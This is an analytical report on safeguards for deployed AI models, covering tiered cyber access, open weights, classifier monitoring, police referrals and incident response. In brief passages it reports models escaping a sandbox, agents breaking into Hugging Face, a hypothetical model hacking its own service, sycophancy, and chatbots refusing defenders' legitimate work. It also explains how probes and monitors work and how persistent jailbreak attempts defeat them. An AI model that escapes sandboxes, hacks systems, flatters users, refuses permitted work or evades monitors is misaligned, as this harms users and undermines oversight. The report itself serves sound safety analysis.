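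OpenAI measures how often a model completes advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or gaining higher privileges on a machine. According to figures The Next Web reported in August, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% through Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which is available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue therefore barely loosens restrictions on the most dangerous requests, and careful vetting matters most for the organizations in Red.

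### Astra for the public and for vetted users

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a question it had left open in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. The company still judged its safeguards sufficient for a release, provided that different users had access to different capabilities.

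The release began on 3 September with a limited group of organizations in Daybreak. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". The public version would review code for security problems but not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI's help pages later described the arrangement as follows.

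| Access | Who can get it | What Astra does | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Threat modelling, code review and repairs, with standard refusals | No specialist cyber models |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organizations | The same as standard | Fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Separately approved organizations | Fewer refusals, for authorized testing and exploit research | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with further approval |

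Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. This is sensible in principle, but neither of OpenAI's two announcements explains how it flags accounts or how their owners can object.

In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone making ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the figure shows why OpenAI did not rely on refusals alone. Its other layers include classifiers and the power to restrict accounts.

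The restrictions also affected legitimate users. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt innocent work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but in a developer's own program the task stops. OpenAI also planned to open Astra's advanced security work to Blue members after the first testers, but its help pages, revised after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, still list only Red members as having access. The delay may reflect real difficulty in calibrating the safeguards, but defenders waiting for access had no date to plan around.

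### Mythos and Argon

Anthropic restricted access further in April 2026, when it gave the public no version of Claude Mythos Preview. It offered the model through a consortium called Project Glasswing, whose members were to find and repair flaws in their own software. WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* names twelve organizations, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and counts more than 40 others. Anthropic still published a model card, a document describing the model and its tests. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the card ran to 244 pages and was the company's first for a model it was not selling.

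In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software developer Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the industry needed time to fix them. In early June Anthropic announced that it was expanding access to around 200 organizations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. 9to5Mac (2026) also quoted Anthropic as saying that models this capable needed stronger safeguards before a general release.

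By September, Anthropic's arrangement looked much like OpenAI's. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, the first for the public and the second for vetted organizations.

Google briefly withheld a whole model. When it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the only outsiders it gave access to were members of its Fairwind Program, which by then had more than 650 organizations. They received a version without the usual cybersecurity guardrails, as Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. Google said it was still strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development, and it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. It gave no date for a general launch.

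Thirteen days later, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. In practice this meant paying customers, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (Oberoi, 2026). Google reported that Argon was good at refusing dangerous requests, but Oberoi noted that these were the company's own results. Outsiders could not tell how much the safeguards had improved in those thirteen days, or whether Google would have launched at about that time anyway.

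Google intends such a delay to give defenders an "adaptation window" before attackers have the same tools. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), which uses the phrase, puts governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used software first. How long the window needs to be depends on what has to be fixed. Thirteen days may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but it's very little for a hospital whose equipment needs testing before anyone may change the software. Anthropic gave its partners much longer. Eight weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it was still keeping models of that class from the public.

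### Three objections to restricted access

Critics of restricted access worry that it concentrates power. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world, and early access to the best security tool is also a commercial advantage. Developers can choose participants to increase sales as well as to meet need. Applicants to Fairwind go through their Google Cloud account team, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* tells organizations that aren't yet Cloud customers how to become customers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI treats defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI declined to name Astra's first testers.

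The companies can reply that large firms maintain software that everyone uses. When Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, people who have never heard of Glasswing are safer. This is a good reason to include the makers of widely used software. It is a weaker reason to include a bank that mainly protects itself, and weaker still for a security company that gains an edge over smaller rivals. Publishing the membership criteria, the list of members and a way to appeal would answer much of the objection without letting in anyone dangerous.

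Critics complain that restrictions delay defenders, as happened in July when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, but the models refused, so they turned to an open Chinese model instead. About 100 security researchers had already argued in an open letter that the US restrictions on Fable 5 took the best models from defenders without removing any real risk. OpenAI accepts that its limits on Astra block some legitimate work (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin argued that without safeguards the same abilities could make attackers more effective.

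Both points can be true, and trusted access is an attempt to address both. But it helps only defenders who joined in time, because those with an intruder already inside the network may not have time to order a hardware key and wait for a review. Such a programme needs an emergency route, perhaps with temporary access under close supervision, or defenders will turn to a model without these checks.

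Restricted access can also leak if an employee shares an account or an intruder takes over a member's systems. If each member independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 members, 18% with 200 and 48% with 650. The true rates are unknown, but adding members to make a programme fairer also makes it harder to guard.

Under Fairwind's rules, Google guards against this by running background checks on organizations, requiring logins that resist phishing, and allowing access only for internal security teams, whose use the organization must track. Rules like these cannot eliminate the risk, but a leak from a hosted model is usually temporary, which is the better answer to the objection. Once the company notices, it can close the account, and the thief loses the model but keeps whatever they have already learned or built with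 it.

### When nothing can be withdrawn

The developer of an open-weight model cannot stop someone from using it by closing their account. People can run copies offline, where the developer cannot monitor them, and can quickly remove the safeguards, as Forkast pointed out when Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes K3's licence as restrictive, but a licence offers little protection because it deters only people who worry about breaking it.

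This changes what a developer has to show before release. If the company hosts the model, it can argue that it will notice abuse and respond, so a fair judgement depends partly on how well it monitors use and how quickly it acts. But a company that publishes the weights has to be confident on the day of publication about every later use, because any mistake will last as long as people keep copies. It learns little from testing how well the model refuses, since users can remove the refusals. The relevant test is what skilled people could do with the model once the refusals are gone, using better tools than exist today.

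Open release has advantages. No company decides who gets access and nobody has to apply, which is why Hugging Face could use an open model when it needed one. Outside researchers can study the model freely, and a hospital can run it without sending data to anyone. For most abilities, these benefits may well outweigh the loss of control. Open release is hardest to justify for the few abilities that could do severe harm.

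Government testers from the United States and Britain tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack, in which each step is a checkpoint on the way to stealing data. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, which the agencies called the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June, reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The later steps are harder, so equal gaps between these averages don't represent equal differences in ability. In an earlier analysis, the British AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind and warned that their growing cyber abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

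That gap also limits what closed programmes can achieve. If it holds, Daybreak and Glasswing give defenders roughly four to seven months before a model of similar ability is free to download. The programmes' value depends on how many flaws defenders repair in that time.

A developer can also try to limit the model's abilities, rather than access to it, by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training. This limit remains when the model's files are copied, and a user cannot turn it off with a setting or a clever prompt. But a user with enough data and computing power can train the missing skills back in, and defenders lose the same skills as attackers. The method also seems poorly suited to hacking, because a model that understands ordinary software very well can work out how to break it. By contrast, a model that has never seen the recipe for a particular poison may be unable to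 supply it.

A developer can also offer a model on its own service for a while before publishing the model's files. This allows a last stage of testing with real users while the developer can still shut off access.

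## Monitoring after release

A company that can shut off access to its product needs to know when to do so. It finds out mainly through monitoring, which means recording how people use the product after release and searching those records for misuse and failure. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists monitoring and access control as the two safeguards that operate at the level of the deployed product.

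### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a man spends an evening telling a chatbot about a former colleague whom he blames for losing his job. He starts with questions about employment law. Two hours later he asks how to find out where the colleague parks, and then how long people go to prison for a stabbing.

The service logs all of this text with the account and the time, and automatic programs then search these logs. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which describes how the company deals with violence, lists classifiers, language models that reason about a case, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. A classifier typically gives each passage a score, and the company chooses the score that triggers a flag. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous users but also more harmless ones. The question about parking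 would probably score low on its own and higher next to the question about stabbing.

A second, more expensive check can consider more context. For instance, a large language model could read the man's conversations from that evening and earlier for signs that he is writing a crime story. If this check upholds the flag, a trained employee reviews it. At OpenAI, reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time, and they work in secure systems with limited access to user data. They can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or send the case for a deeper investigation.

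OpenAI can then warn the man, restrict his account or ban him. After a ban, it may also close his other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones, and he can appeal. If the deeper investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to someone else, OpenAI notifies the police. Some cases begin with a report from a user or an outsider instead of a classifier, as OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* describes.

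### Why most alarms are false

Consider a service with 100 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is dangerous. That makes 1,000 dangerous conversations and 99,999,000 harmless ones. Suppose an automatic check catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, which sounds accurate. It raises 900 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real. In general:

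share of alarms that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of conversations that are dangerous, d is the share of dangerous conversations that the check catches, and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags. When p is this small, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few dangerous conversations. Raising d from 90% to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are real only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting f from 0.1% to 0.01% would increase it from 0.9% to about 8%.

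Now add a second check that keeps 95% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones.

| | All conversations | After the first check | After the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1,000 | 900 | 855 |
| Harmless | 99,999,000 | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share that is dangerous | 0.001% | 0.9% | 46% |

With successive checks, the detection rates multiply, and so do the false-alarm rates. *Road Detection through Supervised Classification* (2016) applies this rule to finding roads in images. In this example, d becomes 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, and f becomes 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. The drop in false alarms makes human review practical. If each case takes ten minutes, reviewing every alarm from the first check would require about 2,100 people working eight-hour days, but reviewing those that remain after the second would require about 39.

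The multiplication assumes that the two checks err independently. They may not, because a realistic murder scene in a novel could set off both. If the second check let through 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, 20,000 false alarms would remain, and about 4% of the remaining alarms would be real.

The second check also misses 45 dangerous conversations, which brings the total missed to 145 a day. The company can't easily find these. A reviewer who read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations from those the system let through would have about a 1% chance of finding even one.

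### How well classifiers perform

For this reason, published detection rates usually come from test sets, in which researchers already know which examples are harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind detects requests for help with cyberattacks. They used a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers the main model computes internally as it processes a request. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, running a probe takes very little extra computation.

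The system let a request through when the probe's score was very low and flagged it when the score was very high. A language model decided the uncertain cases in between, about 8% of the total. This combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. It also has an advantage over the two checks in the example above, where the second check examines only flagged conversations and so can't catch any that the first check missed. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly summary of research, concludes from this work and from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ that combining probes with larger classifiers can reduce both costs and errors.

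Google has put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues report that probes trained on short requests did poorly on very long ones, so the researchers had to design new kinds. They also report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their requests until one works. A high score on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence that a system can stop a persistent attacker. This also applies to Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the classifier it trained in June, which concerned one known technique.

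OpenAI's April description of its monitoring gives no error rates, so an outsider cannot tell whether half of the cases that reach its reviewers are real, or 1%.

### Agents and deleted records

An agent may work for hours and take thousands of steps, such as opening files, running programs and sending messages. A reviewer who reads a worrying chat the next morning may still prevent harm, but an agent may have copied a hospital's patient records by then. Checks therefore have to run while the agent works, and the system has to be able to hold an action until it has been checked.

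Long tasks also produce more false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, a harmless task of 2,000 steps has an 86% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. If the company stopped the agent at every alarm, the agent would be nearly useless for long tasks.

Monitoring is more useful when it shows exactly where in a task the trouble lies. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the company Reflection AI divided records of agents' work into chunks, each a separate request, action or explanation. They used a language model to label the chunks as harmful or safe, then trained a probe on the labels. The probe's score should rise when a user makes a harmful request, fall if the agent refuses, and rise again if the agent later starts to help.

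The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. The researchers set both to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless tasks. At a 5% rate, 100 million harmless conversations would produce five million false alarms, but the harmless tasks were deliberately difficult, so ordinary use should produce fewer. The researchers trained the probe on the same kind of labels that the test used, which probably gave it an advantage.

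Some business customers handle medical records or trade secrets and arrange for the developer to delete their text as soon as the model has answered. An automatic check can still block a reply in the moment, but afterwards a person has nothing to review, and the developer cannot compare today's requests with last week's or give the police a record. OpenAI did not explain in its April description how its process works for such customers. As a compromise, the developer could keep only the flagged passages, but as long as most alarms are false, most of that text would come from harmless customers.

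An AI developer may see only the account of a business that uses its model, not the people who use that business's product. Banning the maker of a talking teddy bear, for example, would cut off every owner. In these cases the business has to do much of the monitoring itself, and the developer should check that it does.

### What developers publish about misuse

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes cases of misuse, including an account the company banned that was linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. That person had been working on covert influence campaigns, one of which targeted Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, according to Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). Other accounts posed as law firms and approached victims of fraud. Case studies like these help other companies recognize the same methods. They don't measure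 how common misuse is, because OpenAI chooses which cases to describe and can describe only those it has detected.

Counts exist for a few categories. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. The centre reviews such reports and sends them to the police. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that the company may file several reports about one user, so the number of offenders is probably smaller. The count may rise because of more abuse, more users or better detection.

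The same page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in that half-year. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 for the previous half-year, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of those. Until October 2026, the company published much less about cases in which it approached the authorities itself.

Some findings came out only through the press. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons and make poisons since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guides. OpenAI's monitoring found these users and the company suspended their accounts, but it did not tell the authorities, and no law required it to. The police therefore had no chance to judge whether any of them was dangerous.

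### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. Eleven days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 without referring her to the police.

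According to Mother Jones (2026), OpenAI's automated system had flagged extensive activity in which the Tumbler Ridge shooter described scenarios involving gun violence. A group of employees debated whether to notify the police, but the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) until after the attack, as the force confirmed (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

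Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to him that, based on what OpenAI could see in June 2025, it had not identified credible and imminent planning. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who return, but the company found this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public.

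O'Leary wrote that the company had already made its criteria for referrals more flexible. It could now recognise a risk of imminent violence even if a user had not discussed a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts helped assess difficult cases. Under these rules, OpenAI would have reported the June account. In the letter, O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the company's automated systems.

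O'Leary said the consultation with experts took place "several months ago", but OpenAI did not tell Global News exactly when the new rules took effect. The date matters because if OpenAI had adopted the rules before the attack and then reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old ones, it might have reported this account in time. Solomon later said that OpenAI had agreed to review its old cases in this way, but the company did not confirm this when BetaKit asked.

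OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", DW reported. In September the province sued OpenAI in California and claimed that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). That is possible, but it depends on what the police would have found and could lawfully have done eight months before the attack.

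More evidence may still emerge. The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its policies and its products' interactions with Van Rootselaar, and the company has asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). In November, a Mother Jones investigation alleged that, in the months before the attack, ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories (summarised in Joveski, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, 2026). If any of that advice came after the June ban, it came through an account that OpenAI had not connected to her.

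OpenAI's monitoring worked until the last step. The classifier flagged the right account, people reviewed it, and some of them considered calling the police. The company then banned the account, which is a more suitable response to a spammer than to a possible killer. A ban prevents the company from monitoring the account further and doesn't alert anyone who could check on the user, and in this case she had another account.

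### When to call the police

The argument for a duty to warn is that the company may be the only one that knows about a threat. In many places, a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must act to protect that person, and a chatbot's developer may have read a more explicit threat. OpenAI had no such rule to follow in June 2025. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, warns that merely restricting who can use chatbots would not close this gap.

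In Florida, a referral by OpenAI helped to stop a man from stalking his former girlfriend. The 25-year-old had written to ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May 2026 federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage. Officers checked on the woman, who had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him, and then arrested him. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. Nobody can know whether he would have killed her. His lawyer said that he had never owned the guns he described, according to 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026).

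The main argument against a broad duty is that it would expose many innocent people. If the service in the earlier example told the police about every case still flagged after its second check, it would report about 1,000 harmless conversations a day. Even if human reviewers cleared 99% of them first, the police would hear about ten innocent people a day, or some 3,650 a year. Some would be novelists. Others would be people in distress who had told a chatbot about a violent thought because they could not tell anyone else, and who might stop doing so once they heard about police visits.

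Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that lower thresholds for police referrals would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that the same standard would presumably spread to emails, text messages and stored documents. He would instead require companies to disclose their referral criteria and publish yearly totals, and would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. Disclosure is worthwhile, but a company can faithfully follow a badly chosen threshold, and OpenAI's change of criteria suggests that its old one was too strict. A rule that requires a target, a method and a date will miss people who mean what they write but haven't settled the details.

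OpenAI now reports many more people than it used to. It previously made 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to Wall Street Journal findings reported in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. Some employees wanted it to make more, while the company's lawyers argued for users' privacy. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter. If both figures count the same kind of case, the rate has risen more than 25-fold.

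OpenAI says its law enforcement referrals have disrupted violent plots. But Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how many conversations they came from. Without data on outcomes, outsiders cannot tell how many of the more than 200 referrals involved dangerous people. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not committed to including these figures.

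One of the two cases OpenAI cited involved a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies, which were also missing from the file in the Florida case. The replies can show whether a user was planning a crime or playing along with a story, and whether the chatbot encouraged him. OpenAI has an interest in leaving them out, so the police should ask for both sides of the conversation.

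In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbots, writes that Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks, and criticises the company for not publishing a threshold for such reports.

A reasonable duty would apply only when a trained person who has read the whole exchange believes the user may seriously hurt someone, even if the user hasn't named a date. Uncertain cases need a response between a ban and a police visit. Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, which would add an independent judgement but show private messages to more people. A company should also apply whatever rule it adopts to old cases.

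### What monitoring cannot see

A product can harm users who break no rules, and monitoring for misuse can miss that harm. Someone who relies on a chatbot for months and gradually withdraws from other people may never write a message that a classifier would flag. The sycophancy of GPT-4o in April 2025 was also a risk to users who broke no rules. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several conversations. Its *Update on mental health-related work* describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These tests help, but they cannot show what happened to real users afterwards. To learn that, a company would have to follow people over time with their consent or work with doctors and outside researchers.

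Harm to people who never use the product is even harder for the company to detect. A group running a fake dating service used ChatGPT to write its advertisements and probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, most likely none of whom knew AI was involved. Advertisements for fake and real dating services look much alike, and the threats and payments took place outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's February report notes that such groups combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models, so each company may see only a harmless-looking part of the scheme. Victims who have no account also need a way to reach the developer, since their complaints may be the first sign of harm.

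The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor the copies other people run, although a cloud company that hosts the model may be able to monitor its own customers. This also limits what banning a user can achieve, because someone who has lost access to ChatGPT or Claude can download an open-weight model and continue with no one reviewing the conversation.

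## Incident response and disclosure

Once a company learns that its product is causing harm, it has to decide what to switch off, whom to tell and when to switch it back on. AI developers were slow to plan for this. In July 2023, leading American companies made voluntary safety commitments. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) compared these commitments with the practice of computer security teams and found several gaps, including in incident response and post-release monitoring.

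Two weeks earlier, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) had proposed a procedure to fill the last of these gaps. A deployment correction is a change made after release to limit harm, from restricting one user to shutting the model down.

### Four stages

O'Brien and colleagues divide incident response into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. They adapted these stages from how security teams handle break-ins.

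During preparation, the company works out what could go wrong, chooses the signs that will trigger a response, builds tools for restricting the model and writes down who may use them. One of the paper's hypothetical cases shows why that written authority matters. At 1 a.m., a model starts to give some users irrelevant answers. When users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. By 5 a.m., the security team believes that someone has hacked the service. The written plan allows the team's leader to shut the model down without waking the chief executive. The team later discovers that the model itself hacked the service.

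In monitoring and analysis, the company watches for the chosen signs and sorts the alarms. An alarm can be real, false, or correct but about a harmless event, such as a test attack the company ordered itself. Real alarms go to someone with the authority to act. Some of the best information may come from outside the company. In another hypothetical case, the company learns from investigative journalists that a political group has used its model to destabilize a small country.

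In the execution stage, the company alerts the authorities, judges how severe the incident is, and then contains and remedies it. Containment stops the harm from spreading, while remediation removes its cause. If a user is designing a dangerous pathogen with the model's help, closing the account may contain the incident. If the user has already circulated the design, it is too late to contain it, but the company can still restrict access to the model to prevent another. Remediation might mean retraining the model so that it no longer gives such help, which can take months of testing, partly because a repair can cause new faults.

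Recovery and follow-up consist of restoring the service, notifying customers, offering them some remedy and finding out why nobody foresaw the problem. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that outsiders should ideally test a repair before relaunch. They also suggest notifying customers in order, starting with those whose use carries the most danger, so that a company running a mental health service is told before someone with a personal subscription.

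The whole procedure assumes that the developer still controls access. It does not work for open-weight models.

### From one account to a full shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues list 20 possible corrections in five groups.

| Correction | Examples | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account, or keep access only for approved customers | From one person to almost everyone |
| Limit frequency | Cap requests per hour or the number of applications built on the model | Mostly heavy users |
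| Restrict abilities | Filter answers, stop customers from retraining the model, or limit what it may do on its own | People who rely on that ability |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or disconnect the model from the web and other tools | Businesses in those areas |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut its power or delete it | Everyone |

A company can combine measures such as filtering answers, rolling back to an earlier version and shutting the model down, and the right combination depends on the harm. Filtering, for example, is well suited to stopping a model from giving out dangerous biological or chemical designs. A rollback, like OpenAI's with GPT-4o in April 2025, is milder than a shutdown because customers keep a working product, but it helps only if the earlier version does not have the same fault.

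Shutting down a model is hard mainly because customers build their own work on it. Suppose an ambulance service uses a model to sort emergency calls, and the developer finds that the model has started to give dangerous medical advice elsewhere. Switching it off would protect the people asking for advice but could delay ambulances. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many customers to depend on it. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model that is part of many other products.

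An outage also hurts the developer. Its customers may move to a competitor and stay there, and its contracts may guarantee a minimum uptime. A less cautious competitor whose product has the same fault can keep selling. Anthropic switched off two models for all its customers in June 2026, but under a government order, so the case is weak evidence of what a company would do by choice.

The remedy is to arrange the fallback in advance. The ambulance service could agree to keep an older model, ordinary software or enough trained staff ready, and the contract could allow the developer to withdraw the model in an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues concede that some customers will still neglect their backups. They add that for some uses it would be safer not to use the model at all than to rely on a fallback.

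### OpenAI's incident plan

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 summarizes the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and the summary matches much of the 2023 proposal. OpenAI accepts warnings from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Staff then decide whether an event qualifies as a safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams need to know. Response teams contain the incident and establish its root cause, scope and impact. Longer-term solutions come after the investigation.

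The summary is much weaker on speed and authority. Its only commitment on timing is that legally required reports will meet their deadlines. It doesn't specify who may shut down a model at night, or what happens to customers who depend on it. OpenAI "may" conduct a review of lessons learned "if needed". The full plan may settle these points, but outsiders cannot hold the company to rules they have not seen.

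OpenAI also uses its judgement in deciding whether to tell victims. Apart from its legal duties, it considers whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable", but it has not publicly promised to tell people or organizations when a model has harmed them.

OpenAI has shown that it will contain a problem before it has a lasting fix. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company had not said when it would resume its largest training run of one type, and its formal review of the July break-in at Hugging Face was still pending. Pausing training is expensive, but it does not cut off any customers, so it is an easier decision than withdrawing a popular product.

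### Four intervals

Anyone can compare incident responses by measuring four intervals:

- Start to detection: from the first harmful event until someone at the company recognizes it.
- Detection to containment: from that recognition until the harm stops spreading.
- Detection to notice: from the same recognition until the company tells the people or organizations affected.
- Containment to lasting fix: from the end of the spread until the company has removed the cause and shown that the repair works.

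If a fault harms people at a steady rate, the total is easy to calculate:

people harmed = people harmed per day × (days from start to detection + days from detection to containment)

Suppose a chatbot's new memory feature reveals the passwords of 30 users a day to strangers. The company notices after ten days and switches the feature off two days later, by which time it has revealed 360 users' passwords. Halving the time taken to switch it off would have spared 30 people, while halving the time taken to notice would have spared 150. A company that publicizes its fast shutdown may therefore have done little about the delay that caused most of the harm.

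Delay does even more harm when the number of new victims per day is growing. If that number starts at 30 and doubles every three days, fixing the fault after nine days instead of twelve reduces the total number of victims from 1,350 to 630, a cut of more than half.

Even after the company contains the incident, it has to tell the 360 people in the original example, because fixing its software doesn't protect them. They remain in danger until they change their passwords. If each has a 1% chance per day of losing money to a thief, about 11 will have lost money after three days and about 94 after thirty.

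While a feature is switched off awaiting a lasting fix, honest users go without it, and the company is under pressure to switch it back on before the fix is ready. If the company gives in, the harm can start again.

These measurements depend on honest dates. A company can make its response look faster by counting from the day managers confirmed the problem instead of the day an engineer first reported it. Investigators need the underlying records to check this. For agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes what incident reports should contain and what companies should keep for investigators, with particular attention to the tools an agent used and its written reasoning. In one of its examples, an agent with access to a user's machine made changes that left the computer unusable, and the agent's final message alone would not explain how.

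### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) that results in death or injury. The second is loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which roughly means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

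New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows much of California's wording but sets a shorter deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it is not yet binding.

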